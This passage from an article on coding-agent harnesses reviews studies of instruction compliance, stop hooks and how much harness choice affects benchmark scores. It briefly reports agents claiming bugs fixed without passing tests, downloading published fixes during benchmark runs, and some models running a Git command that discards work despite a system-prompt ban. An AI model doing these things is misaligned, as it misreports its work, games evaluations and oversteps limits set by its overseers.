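OPENDEV checks the conditions when it builds the prompt. If the agent turned an ordinary folder into a Git repository at turn 20, the prompt would lack the Git rules until something triggered a rebuild, which could lose the cache. OPENDEV also skips any section whose file is missing and starts anyway. This is convenient for most sections but risky for one that contains a safety policy. OPENDEV has four other layers of protection, including limits on which tools an agent can use and requests for the user's approval.

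Bui argues that irrelevant sections waste tokens and also weaken the relevant ones, but publishes no test comparing the assembled prompt with a single fixed one.

### Anthropic's shorter prompt

Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026).

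One reason was that instructions in the system prompt, skills and user requests conflicted. In transcripts of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, a single request could contain both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so. The prompt also repeated instructions from the tool descriptions, a repetition that had helped earlier models. When given examples of tool use, newer models tended to stay close to them instead of considering other approaches.

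The instruction about code comments is an example of this change. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This rule prevented many bad comments by older models, but it was wrong for complicated code and for users who wanted more documentation. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

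Anthropic moved some of the deleted text elsewhere, putting its instructions for code review and verification into skills and its instructions for using tools into the tool descriptions. The result therefore doesn't show that a model works equally well without any of this material.

Shortening the system prompt saves little money. With a 4,200-token prompt, as in the login-bug example, an 80% cut would save about five cents over 40 turns on Claude Fable 5.2. The case for a shorter prompt therefore depends mainly on how it affects the model's behavior.

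Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or give a margin of error, so there could be a small decline despite "no measurable loss". Coding evaluations may also miss the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, which Anthropic says it wrote strong rules to prevent. If removing a rule caused an average of one such accident per 1,000 sessions, there would be about a 60% chance of no accidents in a test of 500 sessions (0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.61). Anthropic's claim also covers only its newest models, and the company says older ones needed some of the deleted rules.

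### Do project instruction files help?

The closest independent evidence concerns project instruction files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of harness and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects with developer-written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. On the 138 tasks, each agent also made an attempt with the developers' own file.

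Generated files lowered the average pass rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the other tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). Generated files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

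A benchmark that only runs tests on the finished code doesn't measure whether the agent used the right package manager, so the flat pass rates don't show that the files were useless to the developers who wrote them. The pass rates do suggest leaving out anything an agent can easily discover from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only requirements that the existing documentation doesn't cover.

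A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), compared a file that was always in the input with files the agent could open when it needed them. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 real tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, three times under each condition.

| Instructions | Claude Code, pass rate | Codex, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Project file always in the input | 55.6% | 56.9% |
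| Files to open on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the study could detect only very large effects. Khatri calculated that it would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also read the near misses and found that the agents had mostly made design or coding errors that the project file could not have prevented.

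One line in a compiler project's instruction file did seem to change how Claude Code worked. It warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, the agent ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 times when the file was always in view and 1.67 times when the agent could open the same text on demand. In both cases, average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and Khatri did not plan it in advance, but the warning plausibly made the difference, because an agent can't tell how slow a test suite is until it has run it.

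### How reliably do agents follow a rule in a file?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how often Claude Code followed a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The project file told it to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Software checked about 16,000 functions from 1,650 sessions.

Without the file, no function had the comment. With a standard 250-line file, Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions. McMillan varied the file in four ways and found no statistically significant effect from any of them:

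- **Length.** Compliance ranged from 60.0% to 67.7% in files of 25 to 500 lines, and was lowest with the shortest file.
- **Position.** It ranged from 61.8% to 67.7%, depending on where in the file the rule appeared.
- **Number of files.** It was 67.7% with one file, 68.2% with two and 61.7% with further files in subfolders.
- **Conflict.** It was 63.7% without a contradictory rule in a second file and 64.1% with one.

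These results fit poorly with some of Anthropic's advice. *How Claude remembers your project* recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because longer files reduce compliance, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. But McMillan's rule was simple and easy to recognise as relevant, and length and conflict might reduce compliance more when a rule takes judgement to apply. The experiment also didn't measure whether the conflict made the model think for longer, which was Anthropic's complaint.

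The task made a much larger difference. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when they built a button and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell within sessions, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each further function. For an agent that starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, ten more functions would give

odds = 4 × 0.944<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.25, or a compliance rate of about 69%

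The real decline was less regular than this. One of the three longer tasks showed no average decline, and McMillan looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. Still, a team that needs the comment on every function can't rely on a rule that an agent follows two-thirds of the time, and should have software add the comment or reject code without it.

### What happens as rules accumulate

Most prompts contain many rules. The sets of instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), which come from real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

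In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Some rules set the length, the first word or the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
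| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of this fall comes from small error rates adding up over many rules, as they do over many steps. A model that followed each rule 99% of the time would follow all 80 rules in only 45% of essays. But the model also seems to follow each rule less often as the number of rules grows. If the rules are independent, Sonnet 5's results imply that it followed each one 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. The rules may have interfered with each other, since fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is harder than fitting in a few.

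With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance for two models, reduced it for two, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. The largest change was a drop of 8.7 percentage points for Gemini. So a builder can't count on the system prompt to get the best compliance from every model, at least when the rules concern one short piece of writing.

Conflict between rules explains some of the decline. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions grows as developers add more, and that this contributes to lower compliance. The earlier *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Claude 3.5 obeyed a limit on characters per line 97% of the time when it was the only instruction, but 2% of the time alongside five others.

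Adding rules can lower compliance even when the rules can't conflict. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of independent word substitutions to apply to meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. GPT-4o mini is old and small, so that figure is a poor guide to the limits of current models.

### Instructions from several sources

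A coding agent receives rules from the system prompt, the user, project files, tools and reminders at the same time. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Tasks had an average of 33 yes-or-no checks, and other language models judged whether the agent passed them.

The models passed 80% to 86% of individual checks on average but passed every check on 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. If its failures had been spread at random, a task with 30 checks would have had about a 1% chance of a perfect score (0.856<sup>30</sup>). Its 28% rate means that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which fits McMillan's finding that the task matters more than the layout of the file.

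The scores may be too high because models did the judging. In one comparison that Kutomanov cites, a judge model rated 65.7% of answers as following all ten of their instructions, while a program that checked the same thing found 21.3%.

Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks in which two sources contradicted each other. Every model usually followed the system prompt over the project file (61% to 94% of cases) and the user over the project file (67% to 96%). When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the models followed the system prompt 36% to 60% of the time. In one such conflict, the system prompt absolutely forbade a Git command that discards work, and the user asked for it. Six models always refused, Doubao-Seed-1.8 refused in a quarter of cases, and ChatGLM-4.6 never refused. Even an emphatic ban in the system prompt is therefore less reliable than blocking the command in code.

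The results also suggest that moving text into files that load on demand may make a model less likely to follow it. Models complied noticeably less with skills than with stored notes about the project. On tasks built around skills, Opus 4.5 passed every skill-related check 58% of the time and MiniMax-M2.1 only 12%. Skills tend to involve several steps, so the difference may not come from where the instructions are stored. But the model also has to recognise that it needs a skill, the same difficulty that left Saha's memory store and Fan's recall tool almost unused. A rule tied to a file path avoids this step because the harness loads it automatically.

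### One rule in three places

Suppose the developer in the login-bug session wants the agent to run the tests after every edit. The developer could put that instruction in the system prompt or in the result of each edit, or write code that checks the work before the agent can finish.

An instruction to run the tests after each edit takes one sentence in the system prompt. It lets the model use its judgement, for instance by skipping the tests after it corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. But Bui saw agents gradually abandon this rule in long sessions.

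The harness could instead add the sentence to the result of every successful edit. This works like an event-triggered reminder, and the model may still not follow it.

For more certainty, the developer can use a hook that runs when the agent tries to finish. *The Stop Hook That Won't Let Claude Lie to You*, by codingwithroby, gives a short script that works as follows.

1. The model writes that the bug is fixed and makes no tool call. Before ending the session, Claude Code runs the script.
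2. The script runs the project's tests. If they pass, the session ends.
3. If they fail, the script returns a refusal and a reason, and Claude Code sends the model back to work.
4. When the model tries to finish again, Claude Code sets a flag called `stop_hook_active`, which shows that the script has already refused once. The script sees the flag and lets the agent stop.

The flag is there because a script that always refuses could keep the agent running forever, and Anthropic advises developers to check it. But in this script, checking the flag lets the agent stop on its second attempt even if the tests still fail. A stricter version could run the tests every time and hand the problem to the user after, say, five refusals. The script also throws away the test output, so the model has to run the tests again to see what went wrong.

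The table compares the three placements over 40 turns with ten edits, at Claude Fable 5.2 prices, assuming a 20-token instruction.

| Placement | Cost of the instruction | Flexibility | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | About 0.03 cents | High, since the model decides when a test is worthwhile | Low in long sessions |
| Result of each edit | About 0.2 cents | High, though the text also appears after trivial edits | Higher, but the model can ignore it |
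| Check before finishing | Nothing if the tests pass, and about 1.6 cents or more for each extra turn if they fail | Low, since the same test applies to every job | The tests always run at least once, but only at the end |

Following the instruction costs far more than including it in the prompt. If the agent runs the tests in a separate turn after each of its ten edits, the input for those turns will cost more than 20 cents, assuming the session grows at its usual rate.

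The check before finishing also differs from the rule the developer wanted, because it only ensures that the tests run at the end. An error from the first edit could go undetected until then. A hook that runs the tests after each edit would match the original rule exactly, and the model wouldn't need to use a turn to start them. But in Khatri's compiler project, ten runs of the full suite would take more than three hours, so the developer would do better to have the agent run a few relevant tests after each edit and leave the full suite to the final check.

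## How much of an agent's success comes from the harness?

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a harness, such as a reminder or a project file. Researchers have also swapped the whole harness while keeping the same model, to measure the harness's total effect. The gaps they found ranged from zero to about 45 points, depending on the model and the harnesses.

### Why there is no fixed share

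*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness, because a language model alone can't edit a file or run a test. A model without a harness would fail every task in Terminal-Bench, and so would a harness without a model. If the two together pass 70% of tasks, we can't sensibly credit 50 points to one and 20 to the other, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

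Researchers can measure how much the result changes when they replace one harness with another. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison on medical tasks, write the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *σ* as

y<sub>mhσ</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>h</sub> + γ<sub>mh</sub> + ε<sub>mhσ</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, α<sub>m</sub> is the model effect (how far the model's average lies above or below μ), and β<sub>h</sub> is the same for the harness. The interaction γ<sub>mh</sub> is how much better or worse a particular pair of model and harness does than those two effects predict. The last term, ε, is the variation between reruns.

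Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Finding the Right Fit* how large an interaction between model and harness can be. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in several harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved in two of those harnesses.

| | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
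| **Average** | **33.5** | **28.5** | **31** |

Claude's model effect is −3.5 tasks and OpenHands' harness effect is +2.5, so without an interaction Claude would be expected to solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6, larger than either effect. OpenHands is the better harness for Claude, and Pi is the better harness for GPT-6 Astra. Each pair has only one scored run per task, so the +6 also includes some rerun noise.

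Studies of individual outcomes add a task effect, because some tasks are easy for every agent and others defeat them all.

### The case for large effects

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) quotes two widely cited spreads in results from other benchmarks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran six harnesses over the same pool of models, and the results spanned 23.8 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran five harnesses with one model, and the results spanned 27.4 points. Both teams have since revised their studies, which now cover seven harnesses each and give different figures.

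Zheng and colleagues also showed that such a spread can be misleading. They ran the harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 programming problems and connected it to the benchmark in two ways. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists the lines to add and remove. With the full adapter, the model edited the files through its tools and the benchmark software produced the patch. The pass rate was 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, from the earlier version.) With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The model and the harness were the same in both cases, so a researcher who had connected one harness badly could have mistaken the 52-point gap caused by formatting for a difference in quality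 between harnesses.

When every harness had its full adapter, the largest gap Zheng and colleagues found between harnesses running the same model was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. This is better evidence, because they averaged three runs on 350 problems. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last with all three models they tested. GenericAgent is designed to save tokens, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it cost a third as much as Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent and a harness that another program had evolved from it, the gaps for the three models fall to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

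The revised *Harness-Bench* tests ten models on 274 general office and programming tasks, with partial credit. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses. For Qwen3.8-27B it varied by 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Part of this gap arose because Qwen called tools that Goose didn't have. It made 69 such calls in the 261 Goose sessions the researchers inspected, nearly all of them to a tool called `read` or `read_file`. Other models read the files through the shell. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other sessions, Qwen worked out the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan or carried it out. The benchmark's largest gap came from 26 further tasks with images or other non-text material, where Kimi K3's average score ranged from 28.1 in Codex to 72.7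 in OpenClaw. That figure is imprecise because there were so few tasks and each was run only once.

A developer would gain less from choosing the right harness than these gaps suggest. Yao and colleagues used one set of tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on other tasks. The share of tasks completed in full was 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with one harness for every model, and the average score hardly changed.

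Claude solved 36 tasks in OpenHands but 19 in Pi, a drop too large to be ordinary rerun noise. Even if the two harnesses had solved no tasks in common, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, and with a realistic overlap the probability would be far lower. However, this is one of the largest gaps among many comparisons, so its size is probably exaggerated.

Li, Zhou and colleagues traced several failures to specific features of the harnesses. Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 of its runs on two benchmarks ended stuck in a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands, which probably helped it in Pi. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request without the new text. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one of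 the stopped runs, the model had already designed a solution that passed in two other harnesses.

The harness also affects some models more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% in Codex to 92.3% in Claude Code, while that of GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across all four harnesses tested.

### Reruns as a yardstick

These gaps mean little unless we know how much scores vary when the same agent is run again. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and compared the score changes from swapping harnesses with those from rerunning the same setup.

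The harnesses were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell and never shortens the history. Liu and Han divided the usable problems in SWE-bench Verified into the 45 that human engineers had rated hardest, at an hour or more of work, and the other 447, of which 445 could be scored. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents had downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. A comparison under those conditions would partly have measured how well each harness searched the web.

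The table shows how many of the 45 hard problems each agent solved. Where a cell has several numbers, they are results from repeated runs. In two cases, technical faults left fewer than 45 scored problems.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 |
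| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21 and 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 |

Each of the three harnesses did best with some of the seven models, and their averages across all seven differed by at most 1.5 points. The largest gap in the first round was with HY4-Preview, which solved 26 problems in one harness and 21 in another. In the second round, it solved 24 in all three.

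Liu and Han also counted how many problems changed from pass to fail or the reverse. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, a harness swap changed 13% and a model swap changed 26%. If a harness were reliably better than another at certain problems, it should outperform the other on those problems again in a second run. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one of two harnesses solved the problem in each run. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven.

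The set of 445 problems allows more precise estimates. The next table gives the difference in pass rate, in percentage points, between each pair of harnesses, with a 90% confidence interval. A positive number means the harness named first had the higher pass rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures cover the 391 problems that all three harnesses completed.

| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
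|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a difference of more than 5 points is unlikely. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, although Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions are about 20 times as long.

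A single run can mislead even with 445 problems. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart. In the second, the gap was 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### The exceptions

OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, likely because of how it handles long replies. Qwen sometimes reached the maximum reply length in the middle of its reasoning. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the session. OpenCode ended 34 sessions this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han excluded the problems on which either harness had reached a limit or lost its run to a technical fault, the gaps shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Raising the maximum length increased successes on the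 affected problems from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard problems, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. That lead was the largest of 21 differences on the hard problems, so it probably overstates the true gap. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were within 2 points. Still, the differences between OpenCode and the other harnesses varied more from model to model than chance would easily explain.

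Liu and Han tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

Their results are compatible with those of Li, Zhou and colleagues because the tests covered different harnesses and tasks. For example, a harness with no time limit on commands may do well on a bug fix that needs only short tests but badly on a Terminal-Bench 4 task that runs for hours.

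### Two more studies with a fixed model

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks, running each model once in each of three harnesses. Qwen passed 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap is a difference of four tasks, and its confidence interval extends from zero to 18 points.

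However, the agents failed in different ways. Those that failed in OpenHands had often accepted a wrong solution or run out of turns. Agents in OpenCode never accepted a wrong solution, by the researchers' classification, but ran out of time more often. The difference matters to anyone supervising an agent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers could limit the number of turns in only two of the harnesses.

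Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared 35 consecutive releases of the Qwen Code harness. They kept the model fixed and ran 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice with each release. The pass rate averaged 30.5%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39%. Token use per task rose by more than 70% over the same releases.

Random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain all the differences between releases. The two runs gave the same outcome for 87.7% of the tasks. If all 35 releases had been equally good, that much noise would typically spread their averages over about 10 points, but the actual averages spread over 16, from 23% to 39%. Some releases were probably better than others, but the harness did not steadily improve. A new feature could also have helped users in ways that a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't measure.

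### What 0.3% of the variance means

The harness seems to matter even less in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses on 642 problems and calculated how much of the variation in pass or fail each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
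| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else | 65.0% |

Average pass rates ranged from 88.5% to 97.1% across models and from 92.2% to 95.2% across harnesses, so the range across models was about three times as wide. The model's share of the variance is about nine times the harness's because variance measures squared distances.

The task and the unexplained remainder also make up almost 97% of the total variance. When a developer compares pass rates on the same few hundred tasks, the task effect cancels out and the remainder largely averages out. Without these two, the harness and its interaction account for about a fifth of the variance that is left: (0.29 + 0.36) / (2.65 + 0.29 + 0.36) ≈ 20%. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, and analysed averages over tasks. They found that the harness and its interaction explained about a quarter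 of the variance. The two studies therefore roughly agree, although their figures of 0.3% and 25% seem to conflict.

The model's share depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. Dan and colleagues compared only three models, all strong, and adding a weak one would have increased the share. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 96% to 98% of the problems in every harness, so a better harness could have helped them very little. Inkling solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. Each combination ran only once, so the remaining 65% mixes rerun noise with any effect of a harness suiting particular problems.

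### Harnesses often differ more in cost

In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 problems in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode over two runs, a difference that could be due to chance. A session in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode, and each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

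The number of turns has a large effect on cost, because the harness resends the history each time. If the system prompt and tool definitions take *P* tokens and each turn adds *g* tokens, the total input over *n* turns is roughly

T = nP + g n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of *n*, so a short system prompt can't make up for many extra turns. The table applies the formula to Liu and Han's measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard problems.

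| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools (*P*) | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Added per turn (*g*) | 1,308 | 1,037 | 1,116 |
| Turns (*n*) | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Estimated total input | 8.7 million | 10.3 million | 4.9 million |
| Actual cost per session | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan |

The harness with by far the shortest prompt used the most tokens, because the model took more turns in it. This token estimate ignores compaction and differences between problems.

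Harnesses that cost more to run do not reliably produce better results. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

The most dramatic published figure is less reliable. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But their figures for Qwen in Goose work out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which is too few to cover a system prompt, tool definitions and a growing history. Goose's counter probably left out most of the text that the harness sent again on each turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. They also treat 40 times the tokens as 40 times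 the price, which ignores the discount for cached input.

### How to test one component

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a todo list helps. The same methods work for a single component.

1. Run the agent on the same tasks with the list and without it, and change nothing else.
2. Rerun both versions. The share of outcomes that change between identical runs shows how much noise to expect.
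3. Pair the results by task. Ignore the tasks that passed in both versions or failed in both, and count those that passed only with the list (*b*) and only without it (*c*).
4. Calculate how often chance would produce a split at least that uneven.

This is McNemar's test, which Fan and colleagues applied to their planning results. It treats each changed outcome as a coin toss. With *n* = b + c changed outcomes and *m* the larger of the two counts, its exact form gives

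p = 2 × Σ<sub>k=m…n</sub> C(n, k) / 2<sup>n</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* outcomes from *n*. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

Suppose 58 of 445 outcomes (13%) change, the same share as in a typical rerun on Liu and Han's hard problems. If 40 favour the list and 18 go against it, the gain is 22 tasks, or 4.9 points, and p is about 0.005, which is good evidence that the list helped. If the split is 33 to 25, the gain is 1.8 points and p is about 0.36, so the gain could easily be chance. Judging whether the list helped therefore requires the direction of the changes as well as their number.

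With 45 tasks, 13% is about six tasks whose outcome changes. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, all six changes would have to favor the todo list, a gain of 13 percentage points (p = 2/64 ≈ 0.03). If five favored the list and one went against it, p would be about 0.22.

Real comparisons from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* show the same pattern.

| Model and harnesses | Solved only in the first | Solved only in the second | p |
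|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling: mini-SWE-agent, Pi | 64 | 27 | under 0.001 |
| Kimi K3: Pi, OpenCode | 6 | 17 | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3: mini-SWE-agent, Pi | 15 | 21 | 0.41 |

The result for Kimi K3 is weaker than it looks because Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no harness made any difference, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

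The number of tasks needed rises quickly for small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ when a share *d* of outcomes changes, a test needs roughly

N ≈ 7.84 d / δ<sup>2</sup>

tasks. With *d* at 13%, a 5-point difference takes about 400 tasks and a 2-point difference about 2,500. Many of the effects reported for reminders and todo lists are closer to 2 points than to 5. Averaging several runs of each task reduces the number needed, because much of the change between two versions is rerun noise.

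### Pass rate and reliability

An average pass rate does not show whether an agent will succeed on the same task every time. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass rate of 50%. But the first succeeds in all of three attempts on 50% of the tasks, and the second on only 12.5%. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of solving task *i*, and attempts are independent, the expected share of tasks solved on every one of *k* attempts is

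R<sub>k</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>

R<sub>2</sub>, the share of tasks solved in both of two attempts, equals the average pass rate minus half the share of outcomes that differ between the attempts. In the study of Qwen Code's releases, the average was 30.5% and 12.3% of outcomes differed, so the agents solved about 24% of the tasks both times. Liu and Han's figures imply that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode, with an average of about 84% on the larger set, has an R<sub>2</sub> of about 80%.

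An aid that adds a few points to the pass rate can improve reliability much more. If a reminder to run the tests raises the chance of success on a routine task from 90% to 99%, the chance of five successes in a row rises from 59% to 95%. To measure that second figure directly, a researcher has to run each task at least five times. Most of the comparisons here used one to three runs, so they are weak evidence of which harness a developer could trust with the same job every day.

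### Why a harness swap can't test a todo list

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ in their system prompts, tools and handling of the history, among other things. If a todo list added 3 points and a long system prompt took 3 away, the two harnesses would score the same, so a near-zero difference doesn't show that each component is useless. A large gap may come from something other than reminders or lists. Known causes include a missing file-reading tool and the way a harness handles a reply that is too long.

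To measure what each part of a harness contributes, researchers have to keep the rest of the harness fixed and switch that part on and off, as Fan and colleagues did with planning. Wang and colleagues built a small harness called MH-Lab for this, with separate switches for planning, summarising the history and listing all the tools from the start.

The mini-SWE-agent results show that a model can fix bugs about as well without a dedicated todo tool or a long system prompt. But most of these problems are short jobs with a single request, and tests on the finished code can't show whether an agent followed a rule such as the one about the `migrations` folder.

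## Do stronger models still need these aids?

As of November 2026, Claude Code versions 2.1.268 and later offer todo tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. The reason given in Anthropic's documentation is that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Developers can turn the tools back on with a setting, but Anthropic recommends this only for applications that read the tool calls to log activity or show progress.

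In May 2026, Anthropic's *Todo Lists* still described the tool as a way to organise complex work and keep users informed. With newer models, the tool serves only to keep users informed.

Anthropic publishes no measurements with the change, but the change is consistent with Fan's finding that planning barely affected the pass rates of the strongest models. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.280 with the default tools, so it presumably had no todo list. It solved 95.1% of 391 bug-fixing problems, so a list could do little to improve results on such tasks.

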